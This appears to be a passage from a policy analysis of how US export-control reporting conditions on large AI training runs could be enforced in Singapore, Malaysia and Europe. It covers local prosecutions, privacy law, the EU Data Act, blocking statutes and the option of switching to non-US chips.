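Singapore has been fairly helpful to the United States, but Prime Minister Lawrence Wong told reporters in Canberra that it does "not enforce America's export controls". He said Singapore does not want companies to use the country to get around those controls, and that the two governments were working out how the United States could do its own enforcement, according to *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026).

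Singapore also wants help in return. Its police asked for information about Supermicro, an American server supplier, and raised the matter with US officials in July 2025. They have repeated the request several times since September and say they have received little. After waiting more than a year, Singapore may be slow to help BIS get records from Singaporean companies.

Singapore will act when somebody breaks its own laws. Between February 2025 and July 2026, it charged four people and four companies with offenses that included fraud in buying servers, which can carry up to 20 years in prison. Such charges could make a reporting condition partly enforceable in Singapore. If an operator there got its chips by promising to report large training runs without intending to, prosecutors might be able to treat the promise as fraud, but they could do much less about an operator that simply forgot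 to report.

Malaysia's laws also regulate the movement of chips. It requires no permit to import AI chips, but since July 2025 it has required one to export high-performance US chips or move them through the country. Its officials regularly visit data centers, including those that Speedmatrix used, and the trade ministry stressed that a visit does not clear anyone of wrongdoing. These officials could help BIS confirm that chips are still in Johor, but Malaysia has no obvious reason to find out what an American company is training there.

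### Privacy law and blocking statutes

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which Norway also applies, is a limited obstacle to reporting because it protects information about people. A developer's company name, chip count and rental dates mostly fall outside it. Conflict would arise if BIS asked for the passports of a customer's owners or a record of which employees had logged in. Under the regulation, a foreign agency's order is not a sufficient reason to hand over personal data unless it rests on an international agreement, though other legal grounds may apply. BIS could avoid most of the conflict by asking only about companies.

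The EU's Data Act also complicates matters for operators in countries such as Germany, because it requires cloud providers to guard against foreign governments' access to non-personal data held in the EU where that access would conflict with EU or national law. Lawmakers were mainly thinking of customers' own data, so an operator's billing records may not be covered, but a detailed log of what a customer ran could be.

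Contracts that block reporting are easier to fix. Cloud companies usually promise to keep customers' business confidential, and a Norwegian court might not accept a US license condition as an excuse for breaking that promise. But the customer here is an American developer, which can agree in the contract to let the operator report. An operator that needs the license can refuse to rent to anyone who won't agree. The customer's consent also answers many privacy objections, though it would not override a national law that forbids the disclosure outright.

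Blocking statutes forbid companies to obey certain foreign laws. The EU's dates from 1996 and applies to a list of US laws, mainly sanctions on Cuba and Iran. The chip export rules are not on the list, although the EU could add them if a dispute became serious enough. China's rules are broader. Since 2021 its Commerce Ministry has been able to forbid compliance with foreign laws that it believes improperly restrict Chinese companies' business in other countries, and the companies affected can sue those that comply anyway. An operator with assets in China might face such a lawsuit if it drops Alibaba to satisfy BIS, but not if it reports a San Francisco developer.

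### Switching to other chips

An operator could avoid BIS's conditions by using chips that are not subject to the EAR. Very few powerful chips fall outside the EAR for now, and using even some of Huawei's Ascend chips is legally risky under BIS's 2025 guidance. An operator in Malaysia might still fill a data center with Huawei chips for Chinese customers, especially if US licenses become slow or intrusive.

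That building would be of little use to the San Francisco developer, which would have to adapt its software to unfamiliar hardware and persuade its lawyers that using an Ascend chip was legal. A developer that wanted to avoid a report could far more easily rent Nvidia chips in Norway.
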